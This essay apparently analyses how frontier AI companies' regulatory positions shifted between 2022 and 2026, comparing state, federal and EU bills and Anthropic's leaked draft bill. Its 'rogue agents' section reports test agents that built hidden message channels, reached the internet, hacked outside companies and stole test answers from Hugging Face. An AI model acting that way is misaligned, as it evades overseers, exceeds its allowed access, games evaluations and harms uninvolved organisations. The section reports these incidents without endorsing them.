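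OpenAI published its blueprint the day Trump signed the order, and Amodei's essay followed eight days later. Under either explanation, companies would be expected to ask for stricter rules at this point. The two explanations are hard to distinguish because Mythos Preview partly caused the new openness in Washington. A company responding directly to the model would have published at about the same time as one responding to Washington's reaction to it.

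The content of the requests helps a little to answer this question. OpenAI's proposed test was compulsory, which went beyond the order, but it included no power to block releases and so stopped just short of the preclearance that the order had disclaimed. Hassabis's voluntary stage, with review up to 30 days before release, closely resembles the one in the order. Amodei asked for the power to block. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) judged that Anthropic's ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. If Anthropic were asking only for what could pass, it would have asked for less, unless it was starting high to bargain.

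Public concern alone did not lead Amodei to ask for binding tests. The public was already uneasy by the end of 2025. The New York Times' *Big Tech gets what it wants* (2026) described parents suing OpenAI and other companies over their children's attachments to chatbots, and grassroots Republicans uncomfortable with the administration's closeness to technology executives. In Georgia, two Democrats had won seats on the utility regulator after campaigning on affordability. Yet in late January Amodei still wanted to start with transparency laws (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He asked for binding tests after Mythos Preview, but by then the White House had also begun to act.

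Amodei could arguably have changed his mind sooner. In November 2025 the British institute estimated that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster estimate. Evidence that accumulates like this doesn't show which month a careful company should have acted in, which leaves plenty of room for politics to influence the timing.

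### The export directive

On 12 June, two days after Amodei's essay, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

As Anthropic understood it, the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique had revealed only a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them too. It thought that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile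 truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

The directive came after the proposals of 2 and 10 June, so it can't explain them. It did test one of them, because it subjected Anthropic to a rough version of the power that Amodei wanted the government to have. Anthropic could easily have dropped the idea then, but it repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic also had a selfish reason to want a statute, since it would have limited what the Commerce Department could do.

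That reason soon applied to the other companies. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* describes companies negotiating with several agencies that were sometimes at odds. Before June, a company that disliked regulation could hope for none. Afterwards, the alternative to a predictable federal process was sudden letters from the Commerce Department, which made a mild federal process look much better. Altman's op-ed appeared 19 days after the directive and Hassabis's framework 32 days after. Both are at least as consistent with a company wanting to avoid harsher treatment as with one having learned something new about its models.

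Companies also helped create the political pressure they were responding to. Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, blamed the directive on Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering", Just Security reports. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, criticised the directive but agreed that Anthropic had "relentlessly raised the regulatory temperature in Washington". Anthropic therefore can't treat the openness of June 2026 as purely external, though an accurate warning would also have added to the pressure.

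### The rogue agents

The Center for AI Safety recounts that from May 2026, OpenAI's agents in separate cyber tests found ways to leave messages for one another and help each other finish. OpenAI noticed on 4 July, when the agents' changes to an internal system caused an outage. OpenAI removed the agents' message board, but within days they had built another, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. Hugging Face later counted roughly 17,600 actions over four and a half days, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*.

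Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and the two companies attributed it to OpenAI's models on 21 July. Anthropic then searched more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found three in which its models had hacked outside organisations, the earliest in April (Chan, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, 2026). All four proposals of June and July appeared before Hugging Face's disclosure, so public reaction to the break-in cannot have prompted them.

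The break-ins better explain the change in September, when Amodei named the Hugging Face attack as one of his two reasons for pacing. Political pressure had also grown in the meantime. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran had introduced a bill requiring developers to be able to shut their systems down, and Senator Bernie Sanders had asked three company leaders to pause development. But it was not clear that a law was any closer. The day before Amodei's essay, Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, predicted difficulties for the Senate bill most likely to pass that year. Amodei asked for more anyway, which suggests he was responding to the attacks more than to the politics. He may also have had commercial motives. Karpf notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and had just reported two consecutive profitable quarters.

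### Similar evidence, different requests

Every large developer learned of the same break-ins, and most had a model that carried one out. A Meta model told to hack a fictitious company broke into a real one with the same name, after a contractor, Irregular, mistakenly gave it internet access. Anthropic traced its three cases to the same misconfiguration (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Google later confirmed that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, also in a test run by Irregular (Willison, 2026).

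People who start with different beliefs can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Suppose a break-in is three times as likely if AI needs binding controls as if it doesn't. After a break-in, a company that thought there was a 50% chance that controls were needed should move to 75%, and one that thought 10% should move to 25%. Both have moved towards controls, though they still disagree. The direction a company moves is therefore a better test of whether it is responding to the evidence than the position it ends up with.

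Anthropic, OpenAI and Hassabis all moved towards stricter rules during 2026. Meta is harder to place because it moved both towards controls and away from them. Days after the company's own incident, Mark Zuckerberg published an essay that called concentrated control the biggest AI risk (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). Meta promised its independent board the power to approve safety criteria for releases, but it also said it was opening the weights of one new model and would soon open a version of another (Axios, *Zuckerberg*, 2026). Zuckerberg may fear a monopoly on AI more than misuse, in which case his beliefs about power determined the policy more than the break-ins did.

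The political explanation has the same limit. OpenAI and Anthropic faced the same president and Congress throughout 2025, but only Anthropic campaigned for a federal law with penalties. Shared technical or political events can explain why several companies moved together in 2026, but not why only Anthropic wanted an official to be able to block a release from the start.

### What would separate the explanations

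The best evidence that proposals follow the technology would be a company acting on a condition it had stated in advance. In March 2025, when regulation had little political support, Anthropic wrote that developers should have to test their systems if evidence showed critical risks to national security. Fifteen months later, it judged that the evidence now existed and asked for mandatory tests. The condition was vague and Anthropic decided for itself when it had been met, but a company that follows the evidence should act this way. OpenAI did the opposite. Altman had asked for licences for future systems, but he dropped the request as those systems came closer.

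It would also be easier to tell whether the proposals follow the technology or the politics if there were another period like early 2025, in which Congress and the White House lost interest in AI safety while models kept breaking out of their test environments. A long run without serious incidents, with much better safeguards, would help too if voters stayed angry about AI.

We can already test this by comparing what a company asks for in different places at the same time. In any given week, it has the same evidence in Washington, Sacramento and Brussels, but the politics differ. If it asks for a strict rule where legislators are friendly to regulation and a weak one where they aren't, the evidence can't explain the difference.

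## What companies did when bills were before legislatures

Between 2022 and 2026 the frontier companies had to take positions on a major law in Europe, bills in several American states, and attempts in Congress to stop the states from passing AI laws.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts its heaviest requirements on AI systems for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. It also requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

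In 2022 EU legislators were debating whether a general model such as GPT-3 should count as high-risk even if its maker intended no risky use. That September OpenAI sent EU officials a paper arguing that it should not. OpenAI wrote that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system by itself, though people could use it in high-risk ways. TIME magazine obtained the paper and reported on it in June 2023, a month after Altman had urged the Senate to require licences. Google and Microsoft had also lobbied for the heaviest duties to fall on whoever puts a model to a risky use, not on its maker. The European Parliament gave the companies much of this in June 2023, when it wrote a shorter, separate list of duties for general models.

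The paper shows that OpenAI was resisting rules for a product it already sold. This doesn't directly contradict Altman's testimony, because he had exempted current models from the licence he proposed.

In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, saying that the code went further than the Act. The signatures are weak evidence of what the companies wanted, since the Act binds them either way and signing makes compliance easier to prove. Meta's refusal is stronger evidence of what it wanted, because it gave up this easier way to prove compliance.

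### SB 1047 and its opponents

State senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have required developers of very expensive models to adopt safety plans, test for catastrophic risks and keep the ability to shut a model down. The state could have sued a developer whose precautions fell short, even before any harm occurred.

The first version of SB 1047 would also have created a state body to oversee developers and imposed duties on companies that rent out computing power, according to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis (2024). By the summer, the bill covered only models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described as "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". This roughly matched OpenAI's 2023 position that strict rules should start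 above the level of existing models.

Meta wrote to Wiener in June with "significant concerns". According to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, Meta objected that the bill required developers to meet standards that didn't exist and placed unrealistic obligations on open-source developers. Google registered its position as "oppose unless amended". The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and its allies went further and asked Governor Gavin Newsom for a veto, saying there was "no fixing this bill". The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents Google and Meta and is partly funded by Google, also published that letter, even though Google itself was open to amendments.

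Elon Musk, by then the owner of xAI, broke with the other companies in late August, writing that the bill was a tough call but that California should probably pass it. The bill would have covered xAI once the company trained a large enough model.

Pressure also strengthened the bill. In June, shortly after workers at OpenAI and Google published an open letter about secrecy in AI companies, an Assembly committee recommended wider protection for whistleblowers, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024). The change would have let employees report any model capable of critical harm to the attorney general, whether or not their company had broken a law.

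### Anthropic's amendments

On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly that it did not support SB 1047 but would if legislators made a long list of changes. It wanted to keep what it called the bill's "safety core". Under its proposal, developers would have to publish a safety plan and be honest about it, but the state would not prescribe what the plan contained. If a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if somebody else had misused the model.

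Anthropic reasoned that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, and that a state agency with no experience building models might well require the wrong things. Its own safety framework was less than a year old, and applying it to a product launch for the first time had "uncovered many ambiguities".

Legislators accepted about half of the list in August.

| Anthropic's request in July | The August text |
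|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division, the new state agency | Yes, though some of its powers moved to an existing agency |
| Allow lawsuits before any harm only over a missing plan, false statements or an imminent catastrophe | Partly; the attorney general could still seek court orders to enforce the whole bill |
| Let the quality of a safety plan count when courts decide liability | Yes |
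| Remove the duty on cloud companies to identify large customers | No |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident, instead of 72 hours | No |
| Narrow the protection of whistleblowers | No |

Liability after the fact is a weak deterrent against the disasters SB 1047 addressed, because a company can't pay out more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $20 billion has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage to the public is $1 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $200 million. The company would have no financial reason to buy a $500 million safeguard that removes the risk, though the public would benefit. Anthropic seems to have recognized some of this problem, since its next letter suggested insurance rules and private regulators as other ways to give companies an incentive.

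In that letter, sent to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the new version's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain of this. It still disliked the attorney general's power to act before any harm occurred, and worried that an agency's rules for auditors might indirectly become rules for developers.

Many of the bill's supporters in the AI safety community disapproved of Anthropic's approach. A year earlier, Amodei had told the Senate that new models should have to pass rigorous tests before release, but his company was now asking California to give up most of its power to enforce the quality of such tests. Some also thought people had read too much into the August letter, which does not ask the governor to sign the bill and includes a page of reasons for hesitating.

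### Amodei's account

Amodei answered his critics in December 2026 in a long post on X, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) printed in full in Chinese. He writes that Anthropic quickly concluded that SB 1047 would almost certainly be vetoed unless at least one large AI company supported it or stayed neutral, and that all the large companies disliked this bill far more than they disliked legislation in general. He didn't count Anthropic, which then had about 500 employees, as large.

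Amodei looked for a compromise. For several weeks he spent hours a day rereading the bill, asking other companies about their objections and studying how laws had worked in other industries. He drafted several alternative designs and wrote most of the amendment letter. Anthropic then tried to get the rest of the industry to soften its opposition. Amodei thinks this nearly worked, but the other companies decided that even the amended bill was too strict. He also called Newsom to repeat Anthropic's cautious support.

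He partly blames the bill's supporters. He thinks they pushed for too strong a bill and made it a partisan cause on social media, which unintentionally helped build the coalition against regulation that shaped the politics of 2025 and 2026.

The letters from 2024 support part of this account. In its July letter, Anthropic argued that a narrower bill could win wider support, so Amodei did not invent the political motive afterwards. But Anthropic also argued at length that the stricter provisions were bad policy. If it believed that, it wanted a lighter bill on policy grounds, and the critics are right that it worked to weaken SB 1047, regardless of how this affected the bill's chances. In his post, Amodei wrote much more about what could pass than about what Anthropic thought was right at the time.

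Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September despite the compromise, objecting that it singled out models for their size and cost and ignored how people used them. His objection was closer to Google's long-held view than to anything in Anthropic's list. Still, the original bill would probably have done no better, since the same companies opposed it and it contained fewer concessions.

Anthropic wrote in the August letter that prescriptive rules might make more sense in "as little as 2-3 years", once the industry knew what worked. That forecast has held up well, as Amodei asked for binding tests less than two years later.

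### The case for a single federal rule

OpenAI (2024) sent Wiener its letter opposing SB 1047 on the same day that Anthropic wrote to Newsom. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models, for three reasons. First, biological, chemical and nuclear risks are matters of national security, and the people who understand them work for federal agencies. Second, if states competed for the few experts, every agency would end up with fewer. Third, a single national policy would help the United States lead on global standards, while a "patchwork" of state laws would slow companies down and might drive them out of California. OpenAI said states could still legislate on matters such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

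Google made a similar case to the White House in March 2025. It argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models, and it called for a single national framework centred on security.

The point about expertise is a good one, because California has no access to classified information about weapons and a state inspector would struggle to judge whether a model's advice on pathogens was dangerous. But SB 1047 mostly left the testing to developers and auditors. Wiener replied that OpenAI's letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). OpenAI also compared AI to the telephone, which it said the federal government mainly regulates, but state commissions set local telephone rates for most of the twentieth century.

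A bigger difficulty is that OpenAI had no equivalent federal bill to offer. The three bills it listed as supporting in Congress would have backed the federal AI Safety Institute, widened access to research computing and paid for AI education, but none would have required a developer to test a model. The trade associations had no equivalent bill either. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) called for a national approach and cited the White House's voluntary commitments as evidence that its members were already helping. Maxwell and colleagues' theory predicts this use of voluntary promises as an argument against legislation.

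OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had also lobbied to lighten the EU's AI Act, which is a single law for 27 countries rather than a patchwork. They may sincerely prefer a single rule, but the lack of one can't be their only objection.

### The moratorium on state laws

In 2025 the House proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules. The moratorium would not have set a national rule in their place, so wanting a single national rule did not require a company to support it. Lobbyists for Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon pressed for it anyway. OpenAI had been asking for preemption of state rules since March, though it tied its request to a voluntary partnership with the government. Amodei publicly opposed the moratorium. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July.

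Supporters of preemption tried again late in the year but failed to attach it to the annual defence bill. President Trump then signed an order against state AI laws. Amodei writes that Anthropic put a lot of resources into fighting each attempt, mostly in private. He also concedes that a leaked draft of Anthropic's own federal proposals would have displaced state law too broadly.

### California and New York settle on transparency

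SB 53, Wiener's second attempt, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. It also protects whistleblowers, and the attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation.

In August 2025 OpenAI wrote to Governor Newsom, without naming SB 53, and asked him to treat a developer as compliant with California's rules if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a testing agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had already signed both, so California would have required little new of it. The public would have had less access to companies' safety frameworks, however, because the EU code mostly has companies send them to regulators, while SB 53 requires companies to publish them.

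Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September, before the final vote. Meta called it a step in the right direction, but only after the legislature had passed it. By then legislators had dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Amodei says Anthropic had earlier written a stronger draft, which the bill's drafters used as one of their sources, but they then had to compromise to keep at least one other large company neutral. Nine months after the bill passed, OpenAI and Anthropic were asking Congress to require outside audits or evaluations.

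New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, required safety plans and quick incident reports, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. It also barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Google, Meta and Microsoft largely left opposition to the bill to trade groups. Anthropic criticised it directly, with Jack Clark complaining that it was vague and that smaller companies could face multimillion-dollar fines for technical violations. The complaint about smaller companies was weak, since the bill applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million on training. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after the legislature agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The rewrite removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fine to $3 million. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result.

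New York's rewrite weakens the complaint about a patchwork of state laws. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as all built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A company that has written a framework for one state can reuse most of it in the others.

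### Two bills in Illinois

OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, as reported in spring 2026. The bill would have shielded frontier developers from liability for critical harms, such as mass deaths, if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed it.

SB 3444 would have left a large gap in liability. If a company published its reports but carelessly overlooked a flaw in its safeguards, and attackers used its model to poison a city's water, victims would have had to prove recklessness to win damages. That is much harder than proving carelessness, which is usually enough. OpenAI supported this stricter requirement weeks before releasing its June blueprint, which relied partly on liability to discourage companies from releasing models that had tested badly.

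The Illinois legislature passed a different bill, SB 315, in May. It requires large AI companies to write risk frameworks and undergo yearly independent audits, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). Edinger (2026) reported in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* that the bill had broad support in the legislature. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

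Anthropic and OpenAI both now praise Illinois's SB 315. Amodei thinks Anthropic played a key part in passing what he calls the strongest such law in the country, and OpenAI wants other states to copy it. OpenAI's support has some value because the law requires audits, which neither California nor New York had required. But holding up the Illinois law as the standard is also a way to argue against stricter ones, and by August OpenAI was doing so in Massachusetts.

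### Massachusetts

In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate added AI provisions to an economic development bill. They would require leading developers to have independent evaluators assess their models' catastrophic risks at least every 120 days and to publish the findings. Ryan (2026) explains in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* that the state could not use the findings to halt development. According to 中财网's *马州AI严审令OpenAI不满 Anthropic大力支持* (2026), the rules would cover companies with over $500 million in annual revenue and carry fines of up to $3 million.

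Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country", while OpenAI prefers the Illinois model. OpenAI's head of state policy, Donnie Fowler, told Ryan that inconsistency between states "doesn't mean safer. It just means confusion". Google sides with OpenAI, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

Fowler compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection that checks the brake lights, and the Massachusetts evaluation to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it. The comparison is fair, but it also shows why someone might want the Massachusetts evaluation. The Illinois auditor mainly checks whether a company follows its own framework. If the framework has no useful provisions on cyberattacks, a company whose model can break into power grids could still pass. The Massachusetts evaluator would examine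 what the model can do, regardless of what the company had promised.

OpenAI also argued that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people. They might, because three evaluations a year would take up the time of the engineers who know the models best. But the reviews would follow a fixed schedule, and no launch would have to wait for one. In its own blueprint, OpenAI asks for a federal evaluation before release, which would delay launches more directly, so its real objection seems to be to a state doing this work.

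Anthropic backed a Massachusetts bill that would require an outside assessment every four months. This was a heavier duty than the risk reports every six months that Anthropic had proposed in its June framework. Its support is hard to explain as an attempt to avoid rules, but it could be an attempt to burden rivals.

The frontier AI provisions may not become law. Mendelsohn (2026) reports in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* that the House passed its version by 148 votes to 2 with nothing in it about frontier AI. A committee from both chambers has been negotiating since 30 July, and the whole bill will fail if they don't agree on a text by 5 January 2027.

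### Companies against bills

The table gives each company's position on the main measures. "Trade groups" means that associations representing the company opposed the bill.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, drafting | Lobbied for lighter duties on general models | None reported | Lobbied for lighter duties on general models | Lobbied for lighter duties on general models |
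| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Refused |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Opposed | Against it in July; cautiously in favour in August | Opposed unless amended | Opposed |
| Moratorium, 2025 | Favoured preemption | Opposed | Lobbied for it | Lobbied for it |
| SB 53, 2025 | Asked for other agreements to count as compliance | Endorsed before the vote | Trade groups | Positive after it passed |
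| RAISE Act, 2025 | Welcomed the rewritten version | Criticised the first version, welcomed the rewrite | Trade groups | Trade groups |
| Illinois SB 3444, 2026 | Supported | Opposed | None reported | None reported |
| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | Recommends it to other states | Supported | None reported | None reported |
| Massachusetts Senate text, 2026 | Opposed | Supports | Opposed | None reported |

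General statements in favour of regulation did not reliably predict positions on specific bills. Altman had asked for a licensing agency, but fifteen months later OpenAI opposed a bill that did not require licences. Pichai and Walker said that AI was too important not to regulate, but Google did not publicly back any of the state bills in the table. Musk was the main exception. He had called for regulation for a decade and then supported SB 1047, even though it would have applied to his own company.

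Detailed statements predicted companies' positions on bills much better than general ones. Google had said since 2019 that regulators should focus on uses of AI, and since 2025 that frontier rules should be federal. Together, these statements predicted almost all of its recorded positions. Meta's defence of open-weight models likewise predicted its opposition to SB 1047. In October 2024 and July 2025, Anthropic described the transparency law it wanted, and it then endorsed SB 53, which closely resembled that description. For OpenAI, the best predictor was whether a bill required much more than the company already did. It accepted the rewritten RAISE Act and the Illinois audits, and resisted SB 1047 and the Massachusetts evaluations.

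Anthropic's record is the most favourable to new rules, but it is weaker on blocking the release of dangerous models, where the company now asks for the most. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act both offered a way to keep a dangerous model off the market, and Anthropic raised objections to both. Those bills came before Amodei asked for a power to block releases in June 2026, so the objections don't show how Anthropic would respond to a similar bill today.

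## Anthropic's public proposal and its draft bill compared

Companies do most of their lobbying in private, so outsiders can rarely compare a company's public proposal with the bill text it offers legislators. They can in Anthropic's case, because the company published its Advanced AI Framework in June 2026, and in October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Outsiders can also compare both texts with the FRONTIER Act, a competing bill that was already before the House of Representatives.

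### How the draft reached Congress and the press

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, explained that policymakers had wanted to see the framework written as a bill. Anthropic drafted one and shared it with a few congressional offices working on AI. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Cimino's explanation at length. The draft was last edited on 29 September, according to *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026). Politico obtained a copy and published it on 16 October. Cimino acknowledged that someone had shared a version with the press, but didn't say who.

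Anthropic stood by the draft bill at first. A spokesperson said it "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) quotes the spokesperson calling the bill's contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

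### Three texts side by side

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with two more sponsors from each party. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The table takes the Act's terms from the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The draft's terms come from Rijo, from Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) and from Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026).

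| | Anthropic's framework, June | FRONTIER Act, July | Anthropic's draft, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which developers need an outside evaluator? | Those above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, with over $500 million a year in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | Those above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Those above 10<sup>25</sup> operations that meet a $500 million revenue test |
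| Who may evaluate? | Qualified independent evaluators | Organisations that the Commerce Department licenses | Organisations that register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves |
| Who pays? | The developer hires the evaluator | The developer hires the evaluator, under federal rules on conflicts of interest | The developer may pay if the payment does not depend on the result |
| How much harm? | A catastrophe | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | The same as the FRONTIER Act |
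| Must the risk be imminent? | Only for temporary orders, if Congress allows them | Yes, meaning "present or impending" | Yes |
| Who can stop a model? | An agency or a court, as Congress chooses | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions it |
| How do courts treat the government's judgement? | Congress chooses | They overturn a final order only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful | They decide every question "without deference" |
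| Can an agency set standards? | It could rate evaluators and assign the best at random | Yes, for evaluators and safety frameworks | No |
| Which state laws go? | Those whose functions an equally strong federal system takes over | Those on disclosure, outside audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks | Much the same, plus state powers to suspend a model over such risks |

All three texts let a company choose its own evaluator. In June, Anthropic expected companies to look for lenient evaluators, so it suggested rating evaluators and assigning them at random. Under the draft, evaluators would certify themselves and the Commerce Department could not set standards for them, so the department would have little to rate them against. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, predicted that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

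The FRONTIER Act deals with this problem by licensing evaluators. Before granting a licence, a Commerce Department official must find that the evaluator is independent of the AI industry and that its testing plan is adequate. The official must revoke the licence if models the evaluator approved turn out to be too risky, unless the evaluator had warned about the problem and the developer ignored the warning. But the Act also shields licensed evaluators from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they caused death or serious injury through wilful misconduct, so a careless evaluator risks little beyond losing its licence.

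The Act's safety standard is also loose. A developer's precautions are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. *The best AI bill Congress hasn’t introduced yet* criticised an earlier version because a cost-benefit judgement sets no minimum level of safety. A company that expects its model to cure several diseases could use the standard to justify a lot of risk.

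#### Rules that can change

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks. It would then review them every year and could tighten them without another vote in Congress. The draft gave the department no power to set standards for evaluators or to define what counts as a safe model. Without that power, officials could not have required the wrong precautions, which Anthropic has long worried about, but they also could not have required the right ones, even as they learned more.

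The FRONTIER Act is more rigid on coverage than Anthropic's draft in one respect, because the Commerce Department may raise the Act's compute threshold but never lower it. Suppose a model just passes that threshold today. If training becomes more efficient as fast as Ball estimates, developers could build an equally capable model a year later that falls below the Act's threshold but still passes the one in Anthropic's draft.

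#### What happens to state laws

Both bills would displace the transparency laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Hashim, and both would leave child-safety laws alone. The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause has no delayed start, so it would take effect on enactment. But large developers would have a year to publish their safety frameworks, and the largest would have to hire an evaluator within a year after the first suitable one gets its licence. Khan feared the same gap between state and federal rules in OpenAI's blueprint. Courts might narrow the gap because the clause covers only state laws that impose "new substantive obligations", though the bill doesn't define "new".

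Preemption is the issue on which the draft departs furthest from Anthropic's public position. In June the company had accepted preemption only if the federal regime was equally strong, but its draft combined preemption with a weak version of the power to block. The framework had, however, listed going to court as one option.

### A model that could help with a biological weapon

Suppose an evaluator finds that a model already on sale would give a novice serious help, unavailable from public sources, in making a pathogen that could kill hundreds of people. The model's safeguards are easy to get around, and nobody knows of anyone planning an attack.

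The FRONTIER Act would probably allow action even without a known plot. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of contributing to harm on the required scale, and an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", so an attack need not be under way. The evaluator would have at most 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could issue a provisional order suspending the model. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this step if the danger was too urgent.

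If the company received the order on 1 March, it would have to stop selling the model as the order directed or face penalties of up to $10 million a day. It would have until 11 March to request a hearing, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to decide. The provisional order would lapse by 15 April at the latest. To keep the model off the market after that, the Secretary would have to make a full written finding and issue a final order, which would last 90 days and could be renewed. The company could ask a judge to review the evidence only after the final order was issued.

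The Secretary could also do nothing, because the Act requires the evaluator to refer the case but only permits the Secretary to act on it.

Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluator would also have 72 hours to report an imminent risk, but the Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal court. The company would argue that nothing is imminent when nobody is known to be planning an attack. The department would reply that the model is already available and that people planning such attacks try to keep them secret. A judge could halt the model for 45 days if they thought "imminent" described the risk, but would leave it on sale if they thought the word described the attack.

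The judge would make that decision without deferring to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider the harm a halt would do to the company, its users and the public. The process might still be fast, since Cimino said Anthropic wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency. But the department would need to have a convincing case ready, and a state could not step in if the department failed.

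The imminence test matters most for misuse, because an attacker gives no warning. Amodei based his 2023 Senate testimony on this kind of misuse, which makes the test an odd choice for his company.

### The case against the draft

Hashim argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably makes it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He objected that the court would have to consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it available. A judge would presumably hear about that harm anyway, because the petition would be based entirely on it. The lack of deference seems more serious, because few judges know how to assess a model's ability to help with a pathogen.

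Whether the draft would weaken the government depends on which existing powers would survive. Stanciuc reports that it bars any other agency or official from suspending a model. Cimino said that it doesn't replace export controls or other national security powers. The Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models in June. If he is right, the draft would mainly take power from the states. The FRONTIER Act also has an exclusivity clause, which would make its emergency orders the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

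Mowshowitz objects to making the government argue its case before it can act. Cimino compared the court process to those for urgent workplace and chemical hazards, but Mowshowitz replied that a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He would let the government take a model down first, then let the company challenge the decision quickly in court.

### The case for the draft

Anthropic had good reason to fear political abuse of a blocking power. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the department excluded Claude from its supply chain after Anthropic refused to relax contractual limits on the model's use. Just Security linked the dispute to speculation about why the June directive singled out Anthropic's models. The court ruled against the company on 25 September, with one of the three judges dissenting, and Anthropic then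 sought a rehearing (Frazier, 2026, *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*). The last edit to the draft came four days after the ruling. The timing may be a coincidence, but a company in this position would want a judge involved before another department could block its models.

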